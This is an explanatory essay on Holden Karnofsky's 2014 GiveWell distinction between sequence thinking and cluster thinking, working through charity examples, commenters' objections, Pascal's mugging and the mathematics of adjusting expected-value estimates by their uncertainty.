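# Sequence thinking versus cluster thinking: Holden Karnofsky's 2014 essay for GiveWell

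## What are sequence thinking and cluster thinking?

Sequence thinking and cluster thinking are two ways of making decisions under uncertainty. A sequence thinker builds a single model, takes a best guess at each question in it, and accepts whatever the guesses imply. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one implies, and combines the results, giving little weight to any perspective that is highly uncertain. Holden Karnofsky drew the distinction in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a June 2014 GiveWell blog post meant to explain how his organization compared good causes.

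Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. Its researchers at first worked within areas they had picked in advance. GiveWell described this as a constraint when it announced a second research arm, GiveWell Labs. It ran Labs with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the partners renamed Labs the Open Philanthropy Project two months after the essay. In *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, Karnofsky (2014) explained that the work had become very different from GiveWell's search for proven charities that help the world's poor. Open Philanthropy became a separate organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Karnofsky led or co-led it until 2023, and in January 2025 he joined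 the AI company Anthropic to work on safety.

In 2014 the staff of GiveWell Labs had to compare giving options with no obvious common unit, such as bednets in sub-Saharan Africa, research on risky responses to climate change, campaigns against the abuse of animals on factory farms, and work to prevent global catastrophes. They could convert every option into a single measure of good done, but only after deciding how much an animal's suffering counts relative to a human's, or how much the far future matters. Many people in effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the ways of helping others that do the most good, had firm answers to such questions, which led some to put animal welfare above everything else and others to dismiss it entirely.

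GiveWell's staff instead rated options on several criteria, using roughly a scale from poor to excellent, and preferred those that scored well on more than one. They expected to recommend giving in several causes without ever resolving the questions that might, in theory, show one cause to be far better than the rest. Some readers found this perverse because, if the aim is to do as much good as possible, a large enough lead on one important criterion should make up for any weakness elsewhere. GiveWell's method limited how much any one criterion could count, and Karnofsky wrote the essay to defend that limit.

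### Probability, robustness and the two views

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of having no effect has an expected value of ten lives.

The arithmetic is easy, but getting the probabilities is hard. Karnofsky compares a 50% chance that a coin lands heads with a 50% chance that a charity will fail for some reason he has not anticipated. Both enter the sum as 0.5, but the second comes from a model of the world that may have the wrong structure or leave out something important. That possibility is called model uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty. Karnofsky calls its opposite robustness, which is roughly the odds that a conclusion would stay the same if one learned more, thought better or improved the model behind it. He admits that the definition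 could be sharper, but he insists that robustness differs from precision, since a result calculated to three decimal places may still be overturned when someone notices a missing factor.

An argument can become more robust even as the estimate behind it gets worse. Karnofsky's example in the GiveWell essay is the case for giving to poor countries, where people have far less and charities say they can save lives far more cheaply. He took the argument more seriously after learning that people he respected mostly agreed with it and that aid agencies had been behind the eradication of smallpox. He also learned that careful, skeptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were impressive but higher than the charities' own figures, so he trusted the conclusion more even though his best guess had become less favorable to it.

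Two further terms, "inside view" and "outside view", describe where a judgment comes from. Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a 2013 essay on forecasting, illustrates them with a project estimate. Someone who breaks the project into steps, estimates each one and concludes that it will take six weeks is using an inside view, which means reasoning from the causes at work in the particular case. Someone who ignores the steps and predicts three months because similar projects have taken that long is using an outside view. Track records, expert opinion and common sense all supply outside views, and a person can hold several that disagree.

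### How the two styles weigh evidence

Karnofsky gives sequence thinking the form "A, and B, and C … and N; therefore X." His example is the economist Robin Hanson's discussion of cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, in which Hanson sets out the propositions that together favor signing up. In cluster thinking, one perspective implies X, a second implies not-X, and a third implies X. The thinker weighs these conclusions, taking into account how uncertain each perspective is, but never merges the perspectives into a unified model. A perspective can be a detailed calculation or a crude observation, such as that plans like this one have tended to go badly.

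Karnofsky calls the limit on uncertain perspectives "sandboxing". In cluster thinking, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. A sequence thinker who accepted the larger figure as a best guess would have to base almost the whole decision on it.

Read literally, this suggests that certainty alone determines a perspective's weight. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, objected to that in the comments. Suppose the reasons against an action are that it would be weird, rude and against company policy, and the reason for it is that one can imagine a nuclear meltdown. A sensible procedure should let the possible meltdown outweigh the other reasons. Karnofsky replied on 21 June 2014 that certainty limits how much weight a perspective can get, but that importance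 also matters within that limit. An extraordinarily uncertain argument can matter only a little, a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are very high, and a highly certain one can matter overwhelmingly. This version states the idea better, but it still gives little weight to a meltdown that one can only dimly imagine.

Sandboxing differs from pessimism about long shots because a cluster thinker may leave a speculative probability unchanged and limit the influence of the conclusion drawn from it. A sequence thinker who distrusts a guess can lower it, or raise the assumed chance of an error from 0.00001% to 1%, and then rerun the calculation. The revised number is still treated like any other, so it dominates the result if the stakes are large enough.

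Cluster thinking often comes with what Karnofsky calls regression to normality. The stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust the argument has to be before he takes it seriously. A cluster thinker can treat this as one more perspective to weigh, which holds that conventional wisdom is right and what seems normal is good. Karnofsky thinks regression to normality is only loosely linked to cluster thinking. A sequence thinker could build the same caution into a model, but in his experience few do.

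Sequence thinking and cluster thinking may both use expected-value calculations and consider the same facts, but they weigh those facts differently. They reach the same conclusion when a calculation is robust enough. Every outside view carries a fair amount of uncertainty, since experts have been wrong and long trends have ended, so a well-founded calculation will outweigh it in either style. In some engineering and scientific problems, the calculation is all anyone needs.

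Karnofsky regarded both styles as simplifications of an ideal way of combining beliefs, which he tried to formalize on a separate page. In a comment on the GiveWell post on 23 June 2014, he wrote that there are few if any pure cases of sequence thinking. The closest example he could name was the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks ways of improving the world by their benefit-cost ratios. Another commenter, Ben Todd, had pointed out that a panel of economists makes the project's final ranking and often departs from the order of the ratios, which sounded to him like cluster thinking. Karnofsky answered that the published reasoning still centered on the ratios and that the panel did not seem to disclose why it changed the order. The exchange suggests that the terms are better used to describe particular steps in someone's reasoning than to sort people or institutions into two groups.

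*Sequence vs. cluster thinking*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, credits Karnofsky with introducing the distinction, but he did not claim the ideas were original. He pointed to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's contrast between "foxes," forecasters who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs," who rely on one big one. He also pointed to Muehlhauser's essay and to Jonah Sinick's case for trusting many weak arguments over one relatively strong one. Karnofsky also named Tomasik's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), which discusses actions that look good across many scenarios, Christiano's *Beware brittle arguments* (2013), and Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* (2013). Beckstead in turn traced many of the ideas in that paper to Karnofsky.

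### Vaccines against space colonization

The essay's main example is a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus. Charity B does basic research meant to improve the odds that humanity eventually colonizes space.

The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for A and B. For A, this is the reduction in a child's risk of death divided by the cost of vaccinating the child. For B, it is the increase in the probability of colonization, multiplied by the value of colonization in lives and divided by the charity's spending. The sequence thinker in the GiveWell essay then adjusts these estimates conscientiously.

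| Reason for the adjustment | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
| Costs may be understated and evidence overstated | cut by 50% | – |
| The calculation is speculative | – | cut by 95% |
| Doubts about the organization's competence | cut by 50% | cut by 75% |
| Expert opinion looks more favorably on A | – | cut by 80% |
| Charities like A have a better track record | – | cut by 95% |
| Share of the raw estimate that remains | 1/4 | 1/8,000 |

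After all this, B still comes out ahead if its raw estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, which is a low bar for a project with astronomical stakes. Karnofsky leaves the quantities as letters, so the figures here are invented. If A spends $50 per child and lowers the risk of death by one percentage point, it saves a life for $5,000, or $20,000 after the cuts. If B spends $1 million a year, raises the probability of colonization by one in a billion, and values colonization at 10 quadrillion lives (a 1 followed by 16 zeros), its raw estimate is ten lives per dollar. After that estimate is divided by 8,000, B saves a life for $800, which is 1/25 of A's cost.

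If B raises the probability by one in a trillion rather than one in a billion, its cost per life rises to $800,000 and A wins by a factor of 40. The choice depends on this guess, yet nobody has evidence that could distinguish the two figures. B's estimate already accounts for expert opinion and track records, about which one can know something, but together they cut it by only a factor of 100, while the two guesses differ by a factor of 1,000.

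The cluster thinker starts from the same material. A's estimated cost per life is strikingly good and seems unlikely to be badly wrong, which is a major point for A. B's estimate is better still, even after the adjustments, but it is so uncertain that it is only a weak point for B. A also seems to be the better organization, experts seem to favor it, and charities of its kind have the better record. Karnofsky is fairly confident in each of those signals, so the cluster thinker chooses A.

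Both thinkers use expert opinion. The sequence thinker uses it to multiply a quantity that could be almost any size by one fifth, while the cluster thinker treats it as a separate judgment whose weight B's enormous stakes cannot reduce. The cluster thinker also reaches a decision without forming any view on how likely space colonization is or how good it would be. Karnofsky openly accepts this, and claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, which he distinguishes from correct beliefs.

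### What sequence thinking is for

Karnofsky defends cluster thinking as the better way to choose among given options, but he says the world has a greater need for more sequence thinking than for more cluster thinking. He felt that effective altruists deferred too little to what seems normal, and that most other people deferred far too much. New ideas will not appear unless somebody follows a chain of reasoning to the end while ignoring expert opinion and custom. Cluster thinkers rely heavily on expert opinion, which is itself partly a product of such reasoning.

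Other people can also inspect a chain of reasoning and attack a particular step. Karnofsky found it very hard to explain which outside views he was bringing to a decision and why he trusted them as much as he did, since many came from experiences he could not easily describe. He judged that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had probably done more good by forcing the staff to clarify and debate their views than by showing some top charities to be more cost-effective than others. Putting everything into one framework also helps against scope insensitivity, the tendency to react to a large problem much as one would to a small one. He was less sure that it protects against bias in general, because when the important inputs are guesses, it often seems possible to reach whatever conclusion one likes.

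Karnofsky bases his claim about understanding on observing the people around him. He writes in the GiveWell essay that people who lean on sequence thinking often ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject and hold worse opinions on it at first, but come to understand it more deeply with study. People who lean on cluster thinking tend to have reasonable opinions from the start and improve much less. He offers no data for this, but it fits how the two styles work. Outside views come from familiar cases and help little in radically unfamiliar ones, where a causal model may still yield a prediction.

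Enough work on a model can also change how much weight it gets in the final decision. Karnofsky at first resisted several ideas because they seemed to rest on naive logic. These included the claims that aid goes further in poor countries than in rich ones and that letting more people move for work could bring large gains, as well as the views of effective altruists focused on the long-term future about which global catastrophic risks were most worrying. He gave these ideas more weight after finding that their proponents had researched them more thoroughly than he had assumed.

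Karnofsky therefore favors sequence thinking for generating ideas, discussing them and understanding a subject, and cluster thinking for making the final choice. GiveWell's staff would work hard to understand the causal chain behind a charity's program and estimate its cost per life saved, but would give the result limited weight when making a recommendation. This approach also gives people who champion an unusual idea a reason to keep working on it. If a cluster thinker sees no flaw in their reasoning but gives it little weight, they can usefully respond by firming up the shakiest estimates or finding support from an unrelated line of argument.

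### Betting on ideas that are probably wrong

Karnofsky makes one exception, for what he calls novel ideas, which contradict conventional wisdom but have a compelling logic of their own. He thinks most of them are flawed but many contain an important insight. Quietly acting on such an idea may do more harm than good, because it is unlikely to be right in its present form. Promoting it in a way that exposes it to criticism can be very valuable, because the idea may improve.

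Karnofsky's rule of thumb is that it makes sense to bet on a novel idea, even one that is mistaken according to cluster thinking, if the bet helps people test and refine the idea and spread its influence, and does not get in the way of more promising bets on other novel ideas. An organization built on a doubtful theory can therefore deserve support, as long as it is good at learning.

Karnofsky uses GiveWell as an example. When he helped start it, he believed many of its founding ideas were probably wrong, especially its theories about how to influence donors. He later called its estimates of the cost of saving a life through the charities it recommended in 2006 and 2007 over-optimistic, and donors who took those estimates at face value achieved less than they expected. But donors who supported the recommendations in a way that GiveWell could point to brought it attention and influence, and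 its methods improved.

Karnofsky concedes in the GiveWell essay that the rule can justify behavior that looks self-contradictory. For example, a person may promote the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people should give away far more of their money, and still give less than it implies they should. This gives people a convenient excuse not to follow demanding principles fully, but the rule's first condition keeps it from excusing everything, because holding a principle halfway and in private does nothing to test it.

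How many such bets to make depends on one's resources. Someone with little money or time may have to pick very few. An organization that influences large sums, as GiveWell did by 2014, can back several causes at once, including ones that rest on contradictory assumptions about the far future or animal suffering.

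## Does cluster thinking lead to better decisions?

Karnofsky uses cluster thinking to make the final choice between options, so his position depends on it leading to better decisions than sequence thinking does. The GiveWell essay gives several arguments for this. He admits that some of them overlap, and none is based on comparing the results of people who use each method.

### One bad step in a long argument

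Sequence thinking often relies on a list of conditions that must all hold. Hanson's argument for signing up for cryonics has ten, and he gives each a probability of 50 to 80%. If each is 65% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten hold is 0.65^10, or about 1.3%. Karnofsky asks what happens if one of the probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000. The chance then falls to about 2 in 10 million, and signing up makes sense only for someone who values revival at nearly 5 million times the cost of signing up, instead of about 75 times. A condition that Hanson never thought of could lower the chance just as much.

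The product is very sensitive to mistakes, but a sequence thinker can allow for them. Suppose each condition independently has a 10% chance of being a blunder whose true probability is close to zero. Each 65% becomes 58.5%, and the chance that all ten hold drops from 1.3% to about 0.5%. This roughly threefold cut is far smaller than the 65,000-fold cut in Karnofsky's example, which would require being almost certain that some step was wrong. Someone who valued revival highly enough could make this adjustment and still sign up.

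Karnofsky also argues that correcting errors should usually push people back toward familiar behavior, because overlooked conditions and inflated probabilities both make a plan look better than it is. This is right when success depends on meeting every condition in a list. It is less clear when a plan could succeed in several ways, because overlooking one of them makes the plan look worse than it is.

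In an online exchange, Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, responded to the complaint that sequence thinkers dismiss a modest policy win because it seems useless without some harder achievement, and so miss the ways it could help by itself. He answered that a sequence thinker can include those ways in the model, and that leaving something out is a different fault from using a single model. If the claim was that people who use single models leave things out more often, he suspected that it rested mostly on vibes. The same could be said of Karnofsky's argument, which shows how badly a chain of reasoning can fail but gives no figure for how often it does.

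### When to distrust one's own reasoning

Karnofsky imagines a drunk person whose chain of reasoning assigns a high expected value to jumping from a height. A young child might reason the same way. Both should recognize that their judgment is poor and stick to normal behavior. A sequence thinker can lower the estimate to account for poor judgment, but the drunk person has to decide how much to lower it using the same impaired judgment that produced it. A cluster thinker limits how much the argument can influence the decision, however high the expected value.

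Setting that limit takes judgment too. A drunk person who feels sure of the argument will rate it as robust, so the limit won't restrain him. A rule adopted while sober, such as doing nothing unusual after several drinks, would protect him better, and a sequence thinker can see the value of such a rule as well as anyone. Karnofsky grants that the comparison fits less well the more rational a person is relative to others. He adds that people easily overrate their own relative rationality, particularly when they judge others by what those people say and ignore how well those people achieve their goals.

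Some violent fanatics look to Karnofsky like sequence thinkers who let one overriding concern dominate everything, as when people used Marxist reasoning to justify enormous harm. He thinks the ends can justify the means, but that the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends has to be. Cluster thinking fits this view easily because under it a large but speculative benefit cannot simply outweigh a near and obvious harm. He concedes that this safeguard is incomplete, since a Marxist may overestimate how robust Marxism is. Deference to what seems normal can also make people go along with terrible practices. In a society that kept slaves, conventional wisdom supported slavery, and some abolitionists were driven by a single overriding concern.

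Karnofsky also expects most of a donation's impact to come from factors the donor never considered, including flow-through effects, the indirect results of helping someone. A calculation built from foreseen outcomes leaves these out, but he thinks outside views often predict them. In his experience, following common-sense morality tends to bring unexpected good results and violating it unexpected bad ones, while expert opinion often indicates which way the arguments one hasn't yet heard will point. The claim about expert opinion seems plausible when the experts have studied the question at hand, but their opinion offers less guidance on space colonization, where hardly anyone has a record of being right.

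Karnofsky also compares unfamiliar subjects to efficient markets. An amateur stock trader should assume that his ideas about a company are worth nothing, however large the potential profit seems, because better-informed people have already traded on whatever he noticed. Likewise, someone new to a subject should assume that a proposed departure from the status quo is probably a bad idea, though this assumption weakens as they learn more.

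The comparison with markets works only to the extent that somebody has done the equivalent of trading. Investors who misprice a stock lose money to those who price it correctly, but donors who choose a poor charity usually never find out, and no one profits by correcting them. A newcomer to a field has good reason to be humble about his ignorance, but that ignorance does not make the field efficient. Karnofsky himself says that some markets are so inefficient that people of modest talent can beat them.

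Karnofsky argues that sequence thinkers settle too soon on a best guess and act on it, when they would do better to look for reasons to revise it. He expects this argument to persuade the fewest readers. The inputs that dominate sequence thinkers' models, such as the value of colonizing space, tend to be the hardest to learn about, so they keep debating questions that nobody can settle. Their calculations also make some options look much better than others, whereas to a cluster thinker most highly uncertain decisions look close, and more research on any of several points might change the result.

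Sequence thinking allows for research, since one can estimate the expected value of learning something before choosing. Karnofsky is describing the habits of people he knows, and he says he has trouble giving convincing examples. Two commenters offered a better reason to keep several perspectives in view. Beckstead pointed out that when two important perspectives disagree, there is often something to learn about one of them. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt likened this to sanity-checking a calculation. He said that if several models give very different answers, one should re-examine the assumptions, but that agreement means little if one had to adjust the models to get it. Karnofsky agreed that this was useful. It supports consulting several perspectives, which a sequence thinker can also do, but it doesn't settle how much weight each should get at the end.

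### The record of forecasters

Karnofsky's most empirical argument is that successful prediction systems resemble cluster thinking more than sequence thinking. He says that in finance, software and political forecasting, they generally combine several models and limit the weight of any one that contradicts the rest. He quotes the forecaster Nate Silver, who wrote in *The Signal and the Noise* that foxes like himself get worried when their forecasts differ radically from their competitors'. Silver also reported a good deal of evidence that group forecasts are more accurate than individual ones, and Philip Tetlock told him that foxes often do in their heads what would otherwise take a group of hedgehogs. Karnofsky adds that if one component of a forecasting system disagreed with the others by a factor of 10^10, the likely explanation would be a coding error.

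In February 2026 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that forecasters' good record of combining predictions does not show that cluster thinking works, because a cluster thinker combines recommended decisions rather than predictions.

Karnofsky's own example of cluster thinking without expert opinion, a baseball game, shows the difference between predicting and deciding. He might expect the home team to win if it has a better record than the visitors and a starting pitcher who wins more often than he loses. If these signs together justify a 70% chance of victory, the home team is also the better bet at even odds. But if a bookmaker pays $10 for every $1 staked on the visitors, a $1 bet on them returns $3 on average, so a sensible gambler takes it even though he expects to lose. The forecast is the same in both cases, but the choice depends on the payoffs, which the forecaster's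 record does not cover.

When the stakes are large enough, there is no longer a limit on how much an uncertain perspective can influence the decision. Suppose one grant will certainly save 10 lives. Most models of a second grant imply that it will achieve nothing, but one model, judged to have a 1% chance of being right, implies a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10 million people. Combining the models as a forecaster might gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The second grant's expected value is still 100 lives, ten times that of the safe grant. A cluster thinker would choose the safe grant because the only perspective against it is very uncertain, but the second grant has the higher expected value under the combined forecast.

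Forecasting records also contain little information about probabilities this small. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1 in 100,000 chance will score almost the same as one who gave it a 1 in 10 million chance. For the second grant, moving from the higher probability to the lower one reduces the expected value from 100 lives to one.

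Karnofsky's remark about coding errors partly withstands the objection. An absurdly large output is a reason to suspect the model that produced it, and forecasters who discard outliers act on that suspicion. Karnofsky noted in reply to Cotton-Barratt that discarding outliers would largely reproduce the tendencies of cluster thinking. If people discard extreme estimates of an action's value before combining the rest, the models that produced those estimates lose their influence. But forecasters can check their results to learn when discarding an extreme figure helps. Cotton-Barratt made a similar point about machine learning, where researchers have well-developed methods for combining models. Those methods rely on data about past outcomes, whereas the models behind hard decisions often predict something nobody has been able to measure.

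The same commenter asked whether cluster thinking is meant as a standard of rationality or as a practical procedure for meeting some other standard. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do. If cluster thinking is a standard, even a perfect reasoner with unlimited time should limit the weight of uncertain arguments. If it is a procedure, it may suit fallible people with limited time and still give the wrong answer in particular cases.

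Most of what Karnofsky wrote in 2014 fits the second reading. He called both styles approximations of an ideal, and told a commenter on the GiveWell essay that cluster thinking usually reaches reasonable conclusions with less time and effort because it tolerates mistakes about any single input. But he believed that the ideal process would itself limit the weight of highly uncertain arguments. The examples of the drunk person and the child support only the practical claim, so he needs the mathematics to support the stronger claim about the ideal process.

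### Objections about scale

Karnofsky admits that limiting the weight of uncertain perspectives can look strange. It may mean giving as much weight to an impression that one charity is better run as to a shaky argument that the other's goal is 200 billion times as important. Several commenters on the GiveWell essay thought this was a real problem.

Robert Wiblin, a prominent effective altruist, imagined comparing a charity that makes space colonization more likely with one that helps people now. In his example, everyone at first believes that the solar system is all there is. That is big enough for the space charity to score five out of five for possible impact, but the charity loses on the other criteria. Then astronomers discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, making the universe 10^22 times larger than anyone thought. The space charity already has the maximum score for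 possible impact, so it still loses by about the same margin.

Wiblin accepted that pure sequence thinking can make people fanatical and is vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which an unsupported claim about enormous stakes dominates the calculation. He knew nobody who favored using only one style. But he worried more about cluster thinking's insensitivity to scale, and conjectured that cluster thinking improves the median result but may lower the average. He argued that it will fail less often, but that its failures will be concentrated in the situations where the potential impact is greatest.

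For example, someone might face 100 choices between a safe option that always saves 10 lives and a speculative one that saves 10,000 people once and does nothing the other 99 times. Always choosing the safe option is right in 99 cases but saves only 1,000 people in total, while always choosing the speculative one saves 10,000. If speculative options paid off only once in 10,000 choices, however, they would save 100 people on average over 100 choices, a tenth as many as the safe option. Wiblin's conjecture therefore depends on how often wild ideas turn out to be right, and neither he nor Karnofsky had a figure for that.

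Karnofsky replied on 13 June 2014 that leaving the decision unchanged after the discovery might be perfectly rational. He said an ideal reasoner trying to maximize expected value could react the same way, and referred Wiblin to his mathematical page. He also rejected the claim about medians and averages. He said he meant the drunk person and the fanatic as cases where sequence thinking leads to clearly irrational behavior, which is worse than being wrong most of the time. He thought his preferred combination could deal with scale, as long as some people explore the issues that seem most important and work to strengthen the case for them.

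This answer is convincing when the enormous number comes from the same doubtful reasoning as the rest of the argument. In Wiblin's story, the number comes from astronomy and is far better established than any estimate of what the charity achieves. Karnofsky limits a perspective's influence according to its total uncertainty, so an argument with weak steps gets little influence even if one of its inputs is solid. That may be sensible, but it means that someone can learn something true and extremely important without changing what they do.

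Beckstead's meltdown example raises the same worry on a smaller scale, since a remote chance of disaster should outweigh any number of trivial reasons. Karnofsky answered that the cap rises with certainty and that importance counts beneath it. This resolves the original example, because rudeness matters so little that even a tightly capped risk of a meltdown can outweigh the certainty of being rude. The problem returns when the opposing reasons are more important. If preventing the meltdown requires cutting off a town's electricity for a day, the cap could make the blackout outweigh the risk of a meltdown, even though the meltdown's expected harm is much greater. Karnofsky was willing to accept such results because, without a cap, a few uncertain numbers would again determine the whole decision.

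Beckstead also worried that a well-run opera charity would score too well. Suppose GiveWell rated charities from 1 to 5 on program quality, organizational quality, room for more funding, and monitoring and evaluation. A superbly run opera charity might get 1, 5, 5 and 5, totaling 16. A vaccination charity with an excellent program and an average organization might get 5, 3, 3 and 3, totaling 14. Karnofsky thought his clarification about certainty largely resolved this concern, although he could imagine preferring a particular opera charity to a particular vaccination charity.

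His clarification does help if one drops the scores. The evidence that vaccines save lives is strong, so a cap based on certainty would leave the vaccination charity's advantage mostly intact. The five-point scale shrinks that advantage anyway because it limits every criterion, including those people are sure about. An argument for limiting the weight of uncertain claims does not justify a scoring system that also limits the weight of well-established ones, so GiveWell's approach of rating options on several criteria needs some other defense on this point.

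Carl Shulman, a researcher on long-term risks, doubted that sequence thinking was the source of the enormous gaps in expected value between causes. He thought the gaps often arise because people make the maximal case for one cause and not for the other. They may assume that work on one cause will have all the leverage of politics, while work on the other will be limited to direct services. Or they may count effects on future generations only for the cause they favor. Shulman argued that if people make the strongest plausible case for each leading option, the expected values will not differ by ten orders of magnitude, though one option may turn out to be harmful. Ordinary evidence can then help decide between them.

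The figures invented earlier for the vaccine and space charities have this imbalance. Before any adjustments, the space charity saved ten lives per dollar, 50,000 times as many as the vaccine charity, because only its estimate included the 10 quadrillion future lives. But vaccines might also make space colonization slightly more likely, by making societies healthier and richer. If $1 million spent on vaccines raises the odds of colonization by one in 10 billion, a tenth of the space charity's effect, the space charity's estimate is only about ten times higher. After the adjustments, including a 95% cut for speculation in the new part of the vaccine estimate, the vaccine charity's estimate is about ten times higher.

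Karnofsky answered on 12 June that Shulman's method would bring causes closer together, but it was hard to say how much closer. Someone still has to guess the flow-through effects of bednets or the chance of averting an existential catastrophe, and the range of defensible guesses is wide enough to overwhelm other important factors. In the example, if vaccines raise the odds of colonization by one in 10 trillion instead of one in 10 billion, the space charity wins by 20 to 1. Karnofsky added that cluster thinking had made him skeptical of claims about massive differences before he considered arguments about flow-through effects. He valued it partly because it let him reach a reasonable conclusion without having to get so many things right.

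### Can many weak reasons hide rationalization?

Karnofsky noticed that intelligent cluster thinkers, when asked to justify a belief, sometimes give one rather unconvincing reason. He suspected that they were often weighing many outside views, could not list them all, and named one of the more important ones. Sequence thinkers who hear only that reason may underestimate the cluster thinkers.

Helen Toner, who later worked for Open Philanthropy, liked the explanation but thought the behavior looked very much like rationalization. A person who is rationalizing also responds to a refuted argument by producing another, whether or not either argument had much to do with the original belief. She asked Karnofsky how to tell cluster thinking from rationalization, in other people and in oneself.

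Karnofsky said that it was often hard, and that he made mistakes in both directions. He usually needed a lot of thought and information to decide, and until then he gave the person's view intermediate weight. He wanted sequence thinkers to be slower to dismiss people, especially those who seemed credible for other reasons. This is reasonable advice about judging others, but it does not answer Toner's question about one's own mind.

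Beckstead was at least as worried about his own rationalizing as about anyone else's. If he has ten arguments for a view and someone refutes one, he can point to the remaining nine. Few critics have the patience to refute several at once, so the view may never face a serious test. He thought a good cluster thinker should re-examine the other arguments whenever someone seriously undermines one.

Karnofsky agreed on 21 June that there was a real danger of people using cluster thinking to rationalize. He noted that people can rationalize with sequence thinking too, but conceded that its transparency may make this harder for those who seek out criticism. This concession is awkward for him because he wants people to use cluster thinking to make the final choice.

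## Can the limit on uncertain arguments be justified mathematically?

Karnofsky tried to justify the limit mathematically three years before the essay. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he criticized donors who rank charities by rough calculations of expected value and ignore how reliable the calculations are. He thought these donors estimated expected value badly because they left out their prior, which is what they believed about an action's value before seeing a particular estimate of it. He did not object to maximizing expected value.

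BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews, made this kind of correction. It gave every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored 4.70.

Charity estimates have no review count, so Karnofsky measured reliability by the likely size of the error. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the formula. If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best adjusted estimate is an average of the prior's mean and the new estimate, each weighted by one divided by its variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0, representing an ordinary action, and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 10 becomes 5 if its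 error also has a standard deviation of 1, but about 0.1 if the error's standard deviation is 10.

### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. Someone who thinks the threat is 99.99% likely to be empty still assigns an expected value of 0.0001X to paying, where X is the harm avoided if the threat is real. The mugger can always name an X large enough that this expected value outweighs the loss of $5.

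Karnofsky assumed that the error in such an estimate has a standard deviation of X, so that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X. Amodei's formula then gives an adjusted value of X/(X²+1). If X is a million, paying the mugger is worth about a millionth of a unit, whereas the 99.99% discount would have left it worth 100. Once X passes 1, the adjusted value falls as the threat grows. The formula is therefore stricter than sandboxing, which only stops a bigger claim from counting for more.

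The result depends on how fast the error grows with the estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this in the comments on GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a follow-up from November 2011. He agreed that larger estimates should have larger errors, but doubted that the error should grow in proportion, and suggested half of X or the square root of X. An error of half of X changes little, since the adjusted value still falls after peaking at 1. An error of the square root of X makes the variance equal to X, and the adjusted value levels off instead of falling.

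| Estimate X | Error of X: X/(X²+1) | Error of √X: X/(X+1) | Error of 1: X/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 500,000 |

If the error grows more slowly than the square root of the claim, there is no ceiling, and a mugger can again win by naming a larger number.

Karnofsky replied that for back-of-the-envelope estimates, the chance that the right figure is zero or less should stay the same however large the estimate is. An error equal to the estimate keeps that chance at 16%. This makes sense for a mugger, who can add zeros to his threat at will. It works badly when the large number is well established, as in Wiblin's astronomy example. Suppose a rough estimate puts a health program's value at 10, and researchers then learn that the disease affects twice as many people as they had thought.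 The estimate and its error both double to 20, and the adjusted value drops from 0.099 to 0.050, so the program looks half as good because it would help more people. Avoiding this would require revising the prior too, since the discovery also changes what to expect from the program before making any rough estimate.

The follow-up post is more convincing about the value of extra evidence. If K independent estimates all give X, each with an error of X, the adjusted value is KX/(X²+K), which peaks at half the square root of K. One such estimate can't raise the adjusted value above 0.5, but four can raise it to 1 and a hundred to 5. Karnofsky used this result to explain why GiveWell examined charities from many angles. He warned that cost-effectiveness estimates are rarely independent, because they tend to rely on the same data and assumptions.

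### Rare but enormous successes

Karnofsky also posted his argument on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, where critics objected to the bell-curve prior. Carl Shulman made the same case in the comments on the GiveWell follow-up. Under a normal distribution, a charity has a one in tens of thousands chance of being more than four standard deviations above the median, and a one in hundreds of billions chance of being more than seven above it. Yet vaccines in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones. Someone who held this prior would sooner suspect a hoax than believe that smallpox vaccination had done far more good than the typical charity.

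Shulman also pointed out that a prior ruling out enormously effective charities has an absurd implication. If humanity has a long future, cheap work that prevents extinction, such as tracking asteroids, does enormous good. The prior therefore implies that humanity has no such future, but nobody should be able to predict that from an opinion about charities.

Karnofsky agreed that a normal distribution of lives saved was unreasonable, but defended a log-normal one, in which the order of magnitude follows a bell curve. He expected his broad conclusion to hold for other distributions too. But switching to orders of magnitude doesn't remove the earlier difficulty. Suppose the prior has a spread of one order of magnitude, and an action's estimated value is a million times the typical one. If the estimate's error is also one order of magnitude, the adjusted median is 1,000 times the typical value.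 It falls to about 1.5 times only if the error is six orders of magnitude.

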